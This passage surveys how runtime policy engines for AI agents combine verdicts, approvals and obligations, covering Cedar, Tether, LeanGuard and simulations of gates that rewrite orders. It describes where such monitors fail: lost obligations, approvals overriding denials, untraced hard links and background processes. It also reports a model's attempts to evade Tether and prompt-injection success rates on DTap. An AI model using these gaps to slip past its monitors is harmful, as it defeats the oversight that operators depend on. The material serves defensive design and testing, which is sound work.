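*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* applies the same idea before an agent starts work, by merging the policies of all the tools it asks to use in a session. Each tool's policy has six parts: the security controls that apply to it and how strictly, the highest sensitivity of data it handles, whether its data must stay inside the organisation, the direction in which it moves data, the network zones where it may run, and the longest session it allows. The *Most Restrictive Set* algorithm merges these policies in four steps:

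1. It looks for outright contradictions, such as one policy that bans external transmission and another that explicitly permits operation on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest level that any tool declares. A tool whose policy does not mention the control has no influence on it.
3. It merges the data rules, taking the highest sensitivity, applying a transmission ban if any tool has one, and intersecting the zones. It rejects the chain if no zone remains, or if confidential or banned data could reach a tool that sends data outside. In its default mode, it also rejects any tool whose own sensitivity level is below the highest in the chain.
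4. It compares the controls set to deny with the merged data rules, which can expose a conflict that needs information from both of the previous steps. If the chain passes, the session gets the shortest of the permitted lengths.

Every merge in the algorithm is a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can tighten the session's limits but never relax them. The paper concludes that a reviewer of an approved chain only needs to assess what a new tool contributes. This is correct if the reviewer compares the new tool with the merged policy, but comparing it with each existing tool in turn is not enough. In the paper's own example, three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, so every pair has a zone in common but all three have none.

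Because the algorithm ignores the order in which the agent uses its tools, it rejects some combinations that can be used safely. For example, an agent that posts a public price list and only afterwards reads salary records has leaked nothing, yet the algorithm rejects the combination. It must do so because the merged policy covers the whole session and does not stop the agent from posting again after it has read the salaries.

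### What an approval can change

In AgentBound, a framework proposed by Kaul and colleagues, each authority returns a verdict together with constraints, obligations and a record of the policy version that produced them. The strictest verdict wins, all constraints apply, the obligations accumulate, and the system keeps every record. Human approval counts as an obligation. An action runs only if the merged verdict is permit and every obligation has been met, so an approval cannot override a denial. This follows from keeping verdicts and obligations separate, though Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

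However, the rule taken literally would also block every action that needs a review, because the merged verdict stays "review" even after the manager has met the obligation. The system therefore needs a second evaluation, as in *Faramesh*, in which the engine that required the approval can return "permit".

Code can fail to keep approvals separate from denials even when the formal algorithm does so. The algorithm in the paper by Tripathi and colleagues tests the grounds for denial first and asks for approval last, so denials stand. In an illustrative code listing in the same paper, however, if any check fails and the tool needs approval, the code returns "require approval" instead of a denial. A user whose role forbids the tool would therefore trigger a request to a manager. Unless the system then evaluates the call again, the manager's approval overrides the role check.

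A single yes-or-no part for approval also doesn't record who must approve. Suppose the finance engine requires approval from the budget holder, and the data-protection engine requires it from the data protection officer. In the seven-part state, both requirements merge into h = 1, and one signature appears to satisfy them. Replacing h with a set of required approvers, merged by union, keeps both names and is still independent of order. Deadlines also need a merge rule. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, a rule that holds a call specifies both an approver and a time limit. O5 requires a single interpretation when two such rules conflict, but doesn't specify which one. Requiring both approvals within the shorter time limit would satisfy O5.

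Two genuine approvals may cover different versions of the same action. Suppose the budget holder approves the order at €4,000. The supplier then raises its price, the agent resubmits the order at €4,400, and the data protection officer approves that version. Both people have now approved the order, but neither version has both approvals. Each approval therefore needs a fingerprint of the version it covers, and the system should count only approvals whose fingerprint matches the call about to run.

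The fingerprint must cover everything that matters to the decision. In the paper's released prototype, it covers the request's method, path and body, the agent, and the policy version, but omits query parameters. Two calls that differ only in those parameters would get the same fingerprint, so an approval of one could count as an approval of the other. This does no harm in the prototype, which never forwards a held call, but a system that forwards held calls would have to include query parameters in the fingerprint.

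### Conditions that nobody can meet

Part-by-part merging always produces a result, but the agent may be unable to use it. The two departments' lists might have shared no tools, or only tools that don't help place an order. Tripathi and colleagues accept an empty set of tools as a valid policy state, and a later check denies any action whose tool is not in the set. The Most Restrictive Set algorithm instead rejects a chain with no common zone and reports the conflict.

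An explicit denial is safer than an allow with an empty list attached, because some software treats an empty list as "no restriction". The Most Restrictive Set algorithm treats a missing list of zones as permission to run anywhere, so implementations must distinguish it from an empty list, which permits none.

Conflicts between obligations are harder to notice, because a conflict doesn't make their union empty. Suppose the data-protection engine requires the company to delete a supplier contact's details once the order is complete, while the audit engine requires it to keep the full order for ten years. Both obligations end up in the merged set whichever engine runs first, and the company cannot meet both. AgentBound makes an action wait until all its obligations are met, which would block the order if both obligations were due beforehand. But these fall due after the order, when it is too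 late to block it, so a system has to look for such conflicts before it runs the action.

The order of the engines matters again if conflicts are settled during the merge, for example by keeping the newer of two obligations. Checking the complete set of obligations for conflicts after the merge avoids this. Turning a conflict into a deny during the merge is also safe, because further obligations cannot remove the conflict and no later verdict can override the deny.

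Even compatible obligations can give different results depending on which the system carries out first. If one engine requires logging the request and another requires removing personal data, logging first puts the personal data in the log, and removing it first keeps it out. The merged set of obligations is the same in both cases and doesn't specify an order, so somebody has to choose one, as with text masks.

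### Obligations that disappear when an engine does not run

All these merge rules assume that every engine runs. Stopping at the first deny gives the right verdict under the four conditions for sequential gating, but it drops the obligations of every engine that has not yet run. If the supplier and access engines would both deny an action, but only the supplier engine's deny carries a duty to alert the fraud team, the team gets the alert only if the supplier engine runs first.

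XACML has the same problem, and there it also affects permitted actions. Suppose one policy permits buyers to create orders, and another permits orders from abroad with an obligation to notify the export office. Neither contains a deny rule. A buyer's order from abroad matches both, and deny-overrides returns Permit whichever policy comes first. But once one policy has permitted the order, a decision point need not evaluate another that can only permit. If it starts with the buyers' policy, it can skip the other, and the order goes ahead without a notice to the export office.

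The committee knew about this when it published the first version. Anne Anderson of Sun Microsystems explained why in OASIS's *Reviewed os 1.0 Draft 3*, a 2003 message to the committee's mailing list. She wrote that deny-overrides was meant to give a determinate decision, but that the committee had explicitly ranked efficient evaluation above a determinate set of obligations. Only the policies that the decision point evaluates return obligations, so users who want a consistent set must define their own combining algorithm, which either fixes the order of evaluation or requires the decision point to evaluate everything.

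Those two remedies have different effects. XACML 3.0 provides the first as *ordered-deny-overrides*, which evaluates policies in the order in which their author listed them. ITU (2013), the International Telecommunication Union's edition of the standard, lists it separately from plain deny-overrides, and the draft successor from OASIS also keeps an ordered and an unordered version. The ordered version makes the set of obligations repeatable, but the set can still be incomplete, and it still depends on order because the position of each policy in the author's list affects which obligations count. If the buyers' policy comes first, the decision point can skip the export office's policy every time. Evaluating every policy and taking the union of the obligations makes the set both complete and independent of order, but takes more work for each decision.

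The export office can also protect its requirement by turning the obligation into a condition. Its policy would then deny any order from abroad unless somebody has already notified the office. Deny-overrides cannot permit an order until it has ruled out a deny from every policy that could return one, so the decision point can no longer return Permit without evaluating this policy. The drawback is that the notice has to go out before the decision, so the office will sometimes be notified of orders that another engine then refuses.

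## Machine-checked proofs: what has been verified and for which code

The arguments so far are short enough to check by hand. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs, including ones too long for that. An engineer writes definitions, a statement about them and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows, no matter who wrote it. The kernel cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. The three engines in this section all use Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, so the definitions can be programs that run.

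When somebody describes a policy engine as verified, the evidence may be any of these, from weakest to strongest:

- **Enumeration of a small model.** A program tries every case, up to some size.
- **Proof about a model of the engine.** The theorem covers every policy and request, but it concerns a simplified copy of the engine, so something else has to connect the copy to the product.
- **Proof about the code that runs.** There is no copy, although the result still depends on the compiler and on everything outside the proved code.

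### Enumerating a five-level scale

Besanson checked order independence by enumeration. His system has five possible verdicts, from admit to block, which can form 780 lists of one to four verdicts (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). His checker ran the system's own merge function on these lists to test that order, grouping and repetition make no difference and that adding a gate never makes the result more permissive. All 17,151 checks passed.

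The checker calls the real function, so it tests the code itself rather than a model of it. However, it covers only lists of limited length. A function that ignored every verdict after the fourth could pass all the checks and still miss a block from a fifth gate. The proof that a maximum doesn't depend on order covers any number of gates, but it applies only if the code computes a maximum. The enumeration is good evidence that it does.

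One check covers the case with no gates, where the merged response is admit. The function passes because its author specified that behaviour. An agent deployed with an empty list of gates would get an admit for every action, and the check would still be correct.

In Besanson's paper, a script rejects the label "machine-checked" unless the statement names the checker and the cases it covered, and only a person may label a statement "proven". The result on order assumes that no gate rewrites the action.

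### Cedar: a proved model and a tested engine

No enumeration can cover every Cedar policy set, because there are infinitely many. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how the developers wrote a second, simpler version of the engine in Lean and proved theorems about it. The part that decides a request, the *authoriser*, takes only a few lines. It collects the forbid policies and the permit policies that evaluate to true, then applies deny-overrides with a default of deny. Four of the theorems describe this decision:

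- If any forbid policy evaluates to true, the decision is Deny.
- If no permit policy evaluates to true, the decision is Deny.
- If the decision is Allow, some permit policy evaluated to true.
- The order in which the authoriser evaluates the policies makes no difference to the decision, and neither do duplicates.

The last theorem holds because the authoriser checks only whether each collection is empty. Neither collection includes policies that Cedar skips because of an error, so the first theorem does not apply to their refusals.

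Refusal preservation also depends on a theorem about which policies Cedar can safely skip. To save time, Cedar can use an index to select a *slice* of the policies and evaluate only those. If the index missed a forbid policy that applied to the request, the refusal would be lost before the merge. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes an index built on the user and the resource that each policy names. For each request, Cedar looks up the user, the resource and every group that contains either of them, and adds the policies that name nobody in particular. A policy that forbids interns to create orders is therefore selected whenever a member of the interns' group tries to create one. By the theorem, a policy outside the slice can never evaluate to true for that request.

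The proofs of these properties were short. Disselkoen and colleagues needed 347 lines for the authoriser and the evaluator, which works out whether a single policy applies. The schema validator took 4,686 lines, and the work exposed four bugs in it, including one that could have made it run forever.

None of the theorems covers the production engine, which is written in Rust. To close that gap, the developers considered writing the whole product in Lean, but few programmers know the language, and debugging would have meant reading the C code that Lean generates. Lean was apparently fast enough, since its authoriser took a median of 6 microseconds in testing and the Rust one took 10. The developers also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

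They chose *differential random testing* instead. A program generates millions of policies, data sets and requests, gives them to both versions and reports any disagreement. One generator creates a schema, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. Purely random policies would mostly refer to attributes that don't exist, so they would test little besides error handling. A second generator deliberately writes conditions that mix up types. The tests run every day, for six hours per property.

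Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, together with testing properties of the Rust code on its own, found 21 bugs. In six of them, the Rust engine and the model gave different results for a single policy with complicated conditions. The test that used several simple policies at once, to focus on how the engine combines them, found no bugs. Eight bugs came from reading policies and writing them back out, which the Lean model doesn't cover. The other seven involved the validator. One of the 21 was in an outside package for reading IP addresses, which the developers eventually replaced with their own code.

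The pattern makes sense, because deny-overrides is a much simpler rule to apply than conditions are to evaluate. But if an engine misreads an address and so fails to issue a refusal, a correct merge cannot restore that refusal.

### Tether: "require" and "grant"

In the *Tether* prototype, Lean executes the same definitions that the theorems describe, so there is no gap between the proved definitions and the running code. Cedar has such a gap, which its developers address with testing. *Tether* suggests that a faster version could be written in a language such as Rust and checked with differential testing, but a separate implementation would bring the gap back.

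A Tether rule applies to a kind of action, such as uploading a file, and returns allow or deny depending on a condition. Within one policy, a deny from any matching rule overrides any allow, and a default applies if no rule matches. A policy can include other policies in two ways. If it *requires* another policy, both policies must allow the action. If it *grants* another policy, that policy's permission can replace the default, but only when no rule in the including policy matches.

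Suppose the purchasing agent wants to upload an order file to a supplier's website. The purchasing policy has no rule about uploads, and its default is deny. A partner policy allows uploads to this supplier. A data policy denies uploads of files labelled sensitive and allows all others. The table shows what happens when the purchasing policy includes the other two policies in different ways.

| What the purchasing policy includes | Ordinary file | Sensitive file |
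|---|---|---|
| nothing | deny | deny |
| grant partner | allow | allow |
| grant partner, require data | allow | deny |
| grant partner, grant data | allow | allow |
| require partner, require data | deny | deny |

Granting the partner policy widens what the agent may do, and requiring the data policy keeps that policy's refusal in force whatever the grant allows. If the purchasing policy grants both, the data policy's refusal has no effect, because a permission from any granted policy replaces the default deny. If it requires both, nothing replaces the default deny, so the agent cannot move even the ordinary file.

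Each row gives the same result whatever order the clauses are written in. *Tether* proves this for rules, requires and grants, including the row that loses a refusal. A separate theorem on preserving refusals applies only to required policies, and shows that if one of them denies an action, the combined policy denies it too. Another theorem shows that if the policy's own rules deny an action, adding more rules cannot reverse the denial.

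The remaining general theorem is that a denied action leaves the monitor's security state unchanged. This matters because later verdicts depend on the labels Tether keeps on files and on what the agent has read. Tether therefore meets a version of the condition on side effects from the discussion of sequential gating, but only for the monitor's own records.

The proofs do not cover a component called Isolate. A coding agent can run arbitrary commands, so Isolate runs each one in a disposable copy of the file system, tracks its calls to the operating system, and translates them into actions such as "copy" and "upload". The verified monitor then evaluates those actions. If Isolate fails to detect a "copy" action, the monitor still works as proved, but on an incomplete list of actions.

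The developers tested Isolate by generating chains of file operations, running them through randomly chosen commands, and comparing the result with the known answer. They also had a language model try to evade the system in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the developers fixed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

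On two collections of recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions. The developers had refined the policy on benchmark traces, and the 344 attacks exclude those that Isolate cannot trace, such as attacks that use background processes. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine. Isolate detects that the search opened a secret file and treats the file as read by the agent.

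### LeanGuard: permits, requirements and forbids

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, also prove theorems about the code that runs, for agents that call tools with structured parameters. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. The system allows a call only if all of the following hold:

1. At least one applicable permit is satisfied.
2. Every applicable requirement is satisfied.
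3. No applicable forbid is satisfied.
4. Every relevant rule evaluates without an error.

For the purchasing agent, a permit might cover creating orders, a requirement might be that the agent has already looked up the supplier, and a forbid might cover suppliers under sanctions. No permit can outweigh an unmet requirement, so a requirement preserves refusals just as a forbid does. The policies for the first of the two benchmarks below express every prohibition as a requirement instead of a forbid. The conditions are joined by "and" and the permits by "or", so the order of the rules cannot matter. The fourth condition is stricter than Cedar's treatment of errors, so a faulty permit can block a call that another permit allows.

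Rules can refer to the past, such as whether something has happened before or has stayed true since some event. Such conditions are easy to program slightly wrong, so the developers also defined them in an independent temporal logic and proved that the running code returns "allow" exactly when the logical definition does. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so checking adds no delay to calls. A script rejects any theorem that depends on "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof.

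The tests used five Qwen models. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With LeanGuard they executed none, as must be true of any system that runs only the calls it allows. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it refused calls without an explanation, and 70.9% when it returned the violated rule and a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

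On DTap, a test of resistance to malicious instructions, attacks made directly through the prompt succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the test policy gave agents no authority to change anything. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and success on them stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded across all domains, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in what the agent wrote to the user.

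### Whether the rules are right

A proof that an engine follows its rules does not show that the rules are right. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the formal policies from the benchmark's written ones, and people corrected them. Two of the resulting rules are stricter than the originals. LeanGuard enforced them as written, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls it stopped on τ²-bench.

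Proofs can help here if somebody writes down separately what the rules should achieve. *Tether* does this for its 24-rule test policy and proves seven statements about sequences of actions of any length. One is that if secret data has not yet reached the agent, it never will. A language model attempts these proofs and the kernel checks them.

A companion tool for Cedar translates policies into logical formulas that an automatic solver can compare. It can decide, across all possible requests, whether one set of policies permits anything that another does not. *AutoCedar* (2026) relies on the fact that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. A company could write a policy that permits only orders from verified suppliers, then check whether its real policies permit any other orders. This check could catch the faulty repair described earlier, which let through a supplier with no "verified"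 attribute, but it cannot detect a requirement that the company forgot to write.

### Whether the request describes the real action

The theorems about Cedar and LeanGuard assume that the structured request they start from is accurate. *Tether* gives an example of how little a command's text may reveal. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then repeats the upload with an identical command. An engine that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two uploads.

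LeanGuard takes its facts from the application's own records, through an adapter that the proofs assume to be faithful. The guarantee is weakest for consent, because the theorem covers whether a valid, unused confirmation exists for the exact call, but not how a conversation with a customer becomes a confirmation. In the experiments, another model did that conversion. A language-model judge flagged 88 τ²-bench conversations as breaking the written policy even though LeanGuard, running with feedback, had allowed every call in them. An audit traced some of these cases to wrong confirmations, some to requirements that nobody had formalised, and some to the judge's own mistakes.

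### Whether two verified engines stay correct together

Suppose a company uses Cedar for access and LeanGuard for spending, with a short unverified program that queries both before making a purchase. Every theorem about the two engines can hold while that program combines their decisions incorrectly. It might make the purchase if either engine allows it, treat a timeout as approval, or send one engine the order at €4,000 and the other a revised order at €4,400.

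Cedar returns Deny both when a forbid policy applies and when no permit policy does. A program that merges final decisions will therefore treat the lack of a permit as a binding refusal, which is the same problem as with the two libraries. It can avoid this by reading the list of deciding policies that Cedar returns with each decision. For a Deny, that list contains the forbid policies that applied, so it is empty if the Deny is only the default. The program must also check the reported errors for forbid policies that failed to evaluate.

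LeanGuard records an allowed call just before running it, so that an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome is unknown. If the joining program consults Cedar after LeanGuard has made that record, and Cedar refuses, the agent may have used up its one permitted change to an order without changing anything. If the program consults Cedar first, LeanGuard never makes the record. The purchase fails either way, but the sequence of the checks may affect the answer to the next request.

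The merge function is easy to check because it is small enough to enumerate, as Besanson did. This covers a part that the proofs about each engine leave out. Establishing that both engines received the same request is harder, especially if one of them can change it. Sankar and colleagues have built a search that finds permissible versions of refused calls and proves that LeanGuard's policy allows them. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, a proposed purchase of 70 might become one of 40. On recorded refusals, the search repaired 88 of the 252 calls whose parameters were the problem, typically in 2 milliseconds. It isn't yet part of the running system. If it were, each proof would cover only LeanGuard's policy, and Cedar's verdict would still be about the original purchase of 70.

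## Simulation: gates that change the action or shared state

The results on merging verdicts assume that every engine evaluates the same action. A *rewriting gate* breaks this assumption because it can change the action or the facts behind it as well as return a verdict. Some agent products support such gates, which are useful when, for example, an agent relies on an outdated price. A rewriting gate can correct the price and let the order proceed, whereas a gate that only allows or denies would have to refuse it. After the correction, though, the other engines' verdicts may still be about the original order, which the agent will no longer place.

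### A correction that makes another verdict out of date

In Besanson's simulation of a restocking agent, the evidence gate checks the data behind an order. The authority gate compares the order's value with a cap, and the resource gate compares its predicted cost and carbon emissions with budgets. When the evidence gate finds an outdated unit cost, it can return "substitute" and replace the cost with one from a *governed buffer*, a store of values the gate accepted earlier.

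Decision 56 in the simulation shows that an order can exceed the cap even when the merge loses no refusal. The order is worth 31.06 at the recorded unit cost and 40.02 at the corrected one, and the cap is 35.54. If all three gates evaluate the original order, the authority gate allows it because 31.06 is under the cap. The strictest verdict is then "substitute", so the order runs at 40.02. If the authority gate evaluates the corrected order instead, the outcome is "escalate".

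If the gates run in sequence, the outcome depends on which goes first. The authority gate escalates the order if the evidence gate has already corrected it, but if the authority gate runs first, it allows the original order before the correction is made. It may also hold an order whose real value is below the cap if the recorded cost is too high.

Besanson calls two gates *coupled* if one gate's correction can change the other's verdict. Formally, this means Gⱼ(a) ≠ Gⱼ(ρᵢ(a)) for some action a that can reach execution, where ρᵢ(a) is the action after gate i has corrected it and Gⱼ(a) is gate j's verdict on a. A designer can draw an arrow from i to j for each such pair. Here, arrows run from the evidence gate to the other two gates. After gate i corrects an action, the system must recompute the verdict of every gate that an arrow from i points to. If the designer may have missed an arrow,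 the safe course is to recompute all the verdicts.

If no correction changes another gate's verdict on any action that runs, one pass over the original action is enough. An earlier draft of the paper also claimed the converse, that one pass is safe only under this condition. A reviewer found a counterexample in which the authority gate's verdict changes only for actions that the evidence gate blocks anyway, so the outdated verdict does no harm.

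### Two corrections in different orders

In a second workflow, where the agent commits to purchases weekly, the resource gate can rewrite orders too. If an order exceeds a budget, the gate reduces the quantity to the largest amount that fits.

Suppose the agent orders 10 units at a recorded price of €5, the true price is €20 and the budget is €100. If the system corrects the price first, the order costs €200, so the resource gate scales it down to 5 units for €100. If the resource gate goes first, the order appears to cost €50 and the gate does not change it. The correction then raises the cost of the 10 units to €200, twice the budget.

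Order also matters when the recorded price is too high. The second row of the table swaps the two prices.

| Recorded price | True price | Correct, then scale | Scale, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €20 | 5 units for €100 | 10 units for €200 |
| €20 | €5 | 10 units for €50 | 5 units for €25 |

In the second row, neither result breaks the budget, but scaling first leaves the shop with half the stock it could have afforded.

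The two rewrites commute if both orders give the same result. Let q be the quantity, p the recorded price, t the true price and B the budget. Ignoring rounding, correcting the price first gives min(q, B/t) units, and scaling the quantity first gives min(q, B/p). These are equal only if the recorded price is right or the full order fits the budget at both prices. Scaling first overspends when the recorded price is too low and the full order does not fit the budget at the true price.

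Besanson tested his own two rewrites on a grid with three values for each of five quantities: the order size, the wrong price, the right price, the cost budget and the carbon budget. The two orders gave different results at 86 of the 243 points. In one of them, 10 units had a recorded price of 5 and a true price of 10, with a cost budget of 60. Correcting first gave 5 units for 50, and scaling first gave 10 units for 100. (Six units would have fitted the cost budget, so the carbon budget presumably removed the sixth.)

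He also tried 200 random points between the grid values, and the results differed at 150 of them. The share rose from 35% to 75% only because the points changed, so neither figure estimates how often order matters in practice, but one point where the results differ is enough to prove that the rewrites do not commute.

### Rechecking the corrected order

The remedy in the paper is to finish all corrections and then evaluate the final order from the beginning:

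1. The evidence gate evaluates the order. If it finds a defect that it can correct, the system substitutes the new value and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as the order value and predicted spending.
2. In the weekly workflow, if the corrected order exceeds a budget, the resource gate scales it down and the system recomputes the dependent values again.
3. Every gate, including the evidence gate, evaluates the resulting order.
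4. The system merges only the verdicts from step 3, using the strictest one, and records the corrections from the earlier steps.

For decision 56, the authority gate now compares 40.02 with the cap, and the order waits for a person. Besanson argues, under seven assumptions, that an order that passes this procedure satisfies every gate when it runs.

| Assumption | What it requires | What could happen otherwise |
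|---|---|---|
| A1, determinism | A gate gives the same verdict on the same order, evidence and state. | An order could pass the recheck by luck. |
| A2, bounded correction | The number of corrections has a limit. | Two gates could keep reversing each other's changes. |
| A3, idempotence | Substituting a value a second time changes nothing. | The recheck could trigger another substitution and make the new verdicts stale. |
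| A4, acceptable substitutes | The evidence gate accepts the values it substitutes. | The recheck could reject every corrected order. |
| A5, recomputation | The system updates every value that depends on a correction. | The authority gate could still compare 31.06 with the cap. |
| A6, final recheck | Every applicable gate evaluates the final order. | One of the merged verdicts could concern an older version. |
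| A7, no simultaneous changes | Budgets and other state stay fixed between the recheck and execution. | Another agent could spend the money first. |

The proof follows directly from these assumptions, because the strictest-verdict merge lets an order run only if no gate holds it, and the gates have just evaluated the order that will run. Besanson limits the claim to the code he tested because A4 depends on how the evidence engine works internally, and he did not verify that.

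The recheck catches any final order that a gate would reject, but the result still depends on the sequence of the gates. If a system scales first in the €5 example, the recheck refuses the resulting €200 order, whereas correcting first leads to a purchase of 5 units. In the €20 example, both sequences pass the recheck, but one buys 5 units and the other buys 10. Somebody still has to choose the sequence. Besanson, whose system corrects evidence first, treats that choice as part of the policy, to specify, version and audit like any other rule.

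### Repeating corrections until nothing changes

Mathematicians have long studied systems in which several rules can each rewrite an object. Such a system is *confluent* if, whenever different sequences of rewrites turn one object into different results, further rewrites can turn those results into the same object. M. H. A. Newman proved in 1942 that if rewriting always stops, it is enough to check this for pairs of single rewrites of the same object. If the check succeeds, every object has exactly one final result. Besanson borrows vocabulary from this theory but does not extend it.

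In his procedure, each gate can correct an order only once. If both gates could instead keep rewriting the order until neither changed it, the overspending in the €5 example would disappear. The first round of scaling would change nothing, the correction would raise the price to €20, and a second round of scaling would reduce the order to 5 units. Both sequences would then give the same purchase.

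Repeating the rewrites does not help in the €20 example. If scaling runs first, it cuts the order to 5 units. The correction then lowers the price to €5, but no later rewrite restores the missing units. The designer can fix this by having the resource gate calculate from the quantity the agent originally requested. Once the price is correct, the next round of scaling gives min(q, B/t) units whatever happened before, so the two rewrites become confluent.

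Adding gates can create corrections that never end. Suppose a third gate rounds small orders up to the supplier's minimum of 8 units, while the budget allows only 5. The resource gate reduces the order to 5, the new gate raises it back to 8, and the cycle repeats. A system that allows repeated corrections therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, and should deny the order when it reaches that limit. Besanson points out that, with three or more rewriting gates, one correction can make an earlier one necessary again, and he leaves the general problem open.

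### What the simulation found

The simulation combined three unmodified engines that Besanson had already published, one for each gate. The orders came from an open data set of online retail sales. He added invented metadata, such as the date and source of each record, and inserted eight kinds of defect at fixed rates. The simulation used no language model. He registered his hypotheses before running the corresponding code and repeated the simulation with 30 random seeds.

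With rechecking, an audit of all 30 seeds found no order that violated a gate when it ran. This confirms that the code follows the procedure but adds little evidence about the procedure itself, because the audit applies the same gates to the same records as the recheck. An earlier version of the audit was even weaker because it built a clean record from the order's own figures. Besanson changed it after a reviewer objected.

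He measured the failure of single-pass checking in a scenario he built for the purpose. In an average of 207.5 decisions per seed (95% confidence interval 201.3 to 213.7), rechecking and single-pass checking disagreed on whether an order should run, or a violation resulted. In another 191.3 decisions per seed, only the label differed, for example "admit" instead of "substitute".

The average of 207.5 mainly counts how many corrections that raised an order's value the inserted defects produced. Each decision listed in the paper has its own cap, and whenever the correction changed the order's value, the cap lies halfway between the values before and after. Decision 56, for example, has a cap of 35.54, halfway between 31.06 and 40.02. Any correction that raised the value therefore crossed the cap. In the run that the paper describes in detail, all 239 failures were orders that ran above the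 cap, and none was a good order that single-pass checking held.

The system also never held a clean order that was authorised and within budget, but this reported rate of zero excludes orders with defective data. In the baseline scenario of the detailed run, the evidence gate held 572 of 10,164 decisions because of defects it could not correct. A company might accept losing the value of those orders, which would have been about 42,000 with clean data, compared with about 760,000 for the orders that ran.

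These results show that the failure can happen and that the recheck prevents it in this system. They do not measure how often real systems fail this way, since one author wrote the paper and all three engines and chose the defects and caps. Another company's automated agent reviewed the work in four rounds and found mistakes, including a random seed that depended on the code version, so the reported number of differing off-grid points changed with every version. But Besanson's AI assistant wrote the instructions for the reviews and decided how to respond to them, and he says they do not replace human peer review.

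### Errors that enter the governed buffer

The recheck relies on values in the governed buffer, which can be wrong because the evidence gate cannot detect every defect. In the baseline run, the gate detected none of the 329 records whose prices were wrong but plausible. Some of those accepted prices could then enter the buffer and later serve as corrections.

Suppose a product costs €20, and a faulty feed reports €12 on Monday. The price looks plausible, so the gate accepts and stores it. On Tuesday the price record is out of date, and the gate replaces it with €12. The recheck now values an order for 10 units at €120, although it costs €200. If the cap is €150, every gate allows the order. All seven assumptions hold, but the order still exceeds the limit the cap's owner intended.

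Besanson tested two protections. The *quarantine* uses a new value only after the gate has accepted three consistent values in a row. The other uses the median of the last three values, so a single outlier has no effect. The table shows how many corrections per seed used a contaminated value, on average.

| Protection | Daily workflow | Weekly workflow |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.70 | 1.83 |
| quarantine | 0.20 | 0.07 |
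| median of three | 1.83 | 0.13 |

Besanson had registered a test in which each protection had to reduce the number of contaminated corrections on every seed. Both protections passed in the daily workflow. The test failed in the weekly workflow because some seeds produced no contaminated corrections even without protection, which left nothing to reduce. Besanson reports this as a failure and attributes it to the small number of corrections. That explanation is convincing because the averages fall sharply in both workflows, but his registered prediction was still wrong for the weekly workflow.

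These counts do not include one drawback of the quarantine. After a genuine price rise, the buffer keeps supplying the old price until three new values agree. In the daily workflow, the median made contaminated corrections rarer, but the average difference in value only fell from 2.21 to 2.02, which suggests that the remaining errors were almost as large as before.

When someone finds a bad value, the company also needs to know which orders relied on it. An earlier version of the system identified each buffer entry only by its product and value. As a result, 3,478 corrections pointed to 62 identifiers, and repeated entries of the same price could not be told apart. The current version logs each entry as a separate event, so an auditor can trace every correction to the entry it used.

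### Earlier work on monitors that change behaviour

Security researchers worked on monitors that intervene in a running program long before language-model agents existed. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) builds on *edit automata*, abstract machines that read a program's actions one by one and can stop the sequence, suppress an action or insert a new one. A rewriting gate makes similar changes to a single proposed action.

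How much such a machine can enforce depends on what it controls. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), a monitor can enforce some additional rules by holding actions back until the sequence becomes acceptable, then releasing them. It cannot do this with actions it can only observe or suppress. For example, a gateway can hold back a purchase order only if the agent has no other route to the supplier.

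In *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker give each policy one set of actions that it regulates and another that it may suppress or perform itself. Two policies may run in parallel only if neither may suppress or perform an action that the other regulates. Suppose one policy closes any files that a program leaves open, and another logs every file action. If they ran in parallel, the log would miss the closures, so the type checker rejects the combination. The programmer can then put the policies in an explicit sequence, where the second receives the output of the first.

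This rule resembles Besanson's arrows between gates. A gate that changes the price overlaps with one that reads the order value, so the two should not run in parallel without a recheck. Running them in a fixed order handles only one direction, because the first gate never evaluates the second gate's changes, but a final recheck covers both directions.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) state a similar condition for agents in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. Monitors combine without interference if no two observe the same kind of event. If they share events, the designer has to prove each monitor correct under stated assumptions about the others, which can take exponentially more work. The condition helps little with a purchase, because the access, spending and supplier engines all examine the same order.

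Monitors that only delay events can also interfere. Pinisetty, Pradhan, Roop and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, study monitors that release the longest initial part of a sequence that satisfies a rule and hold back the rest. Suppose one monitor releases events only in complete pairs and another only in complete threes. Four events arrive:

- With the pairs monitor first, it passes on all four events, and the other releases three, which splits a pair.
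- With the threes monitor first, it passes on three events, and the other releases two, which splits a group of three.
- A single monitor for both rules would release nothing until the sixth event.

Running both monitors on the original events and keeping the shorter output does not help either, because it also releases three events. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that another parallel scheme works for every rule a finite-state machine can check. It releases more events only when both monitors would release the whole sequence so far. Both monitors therefore have to accept the same output, much as every gate has to accept the same corrected order.

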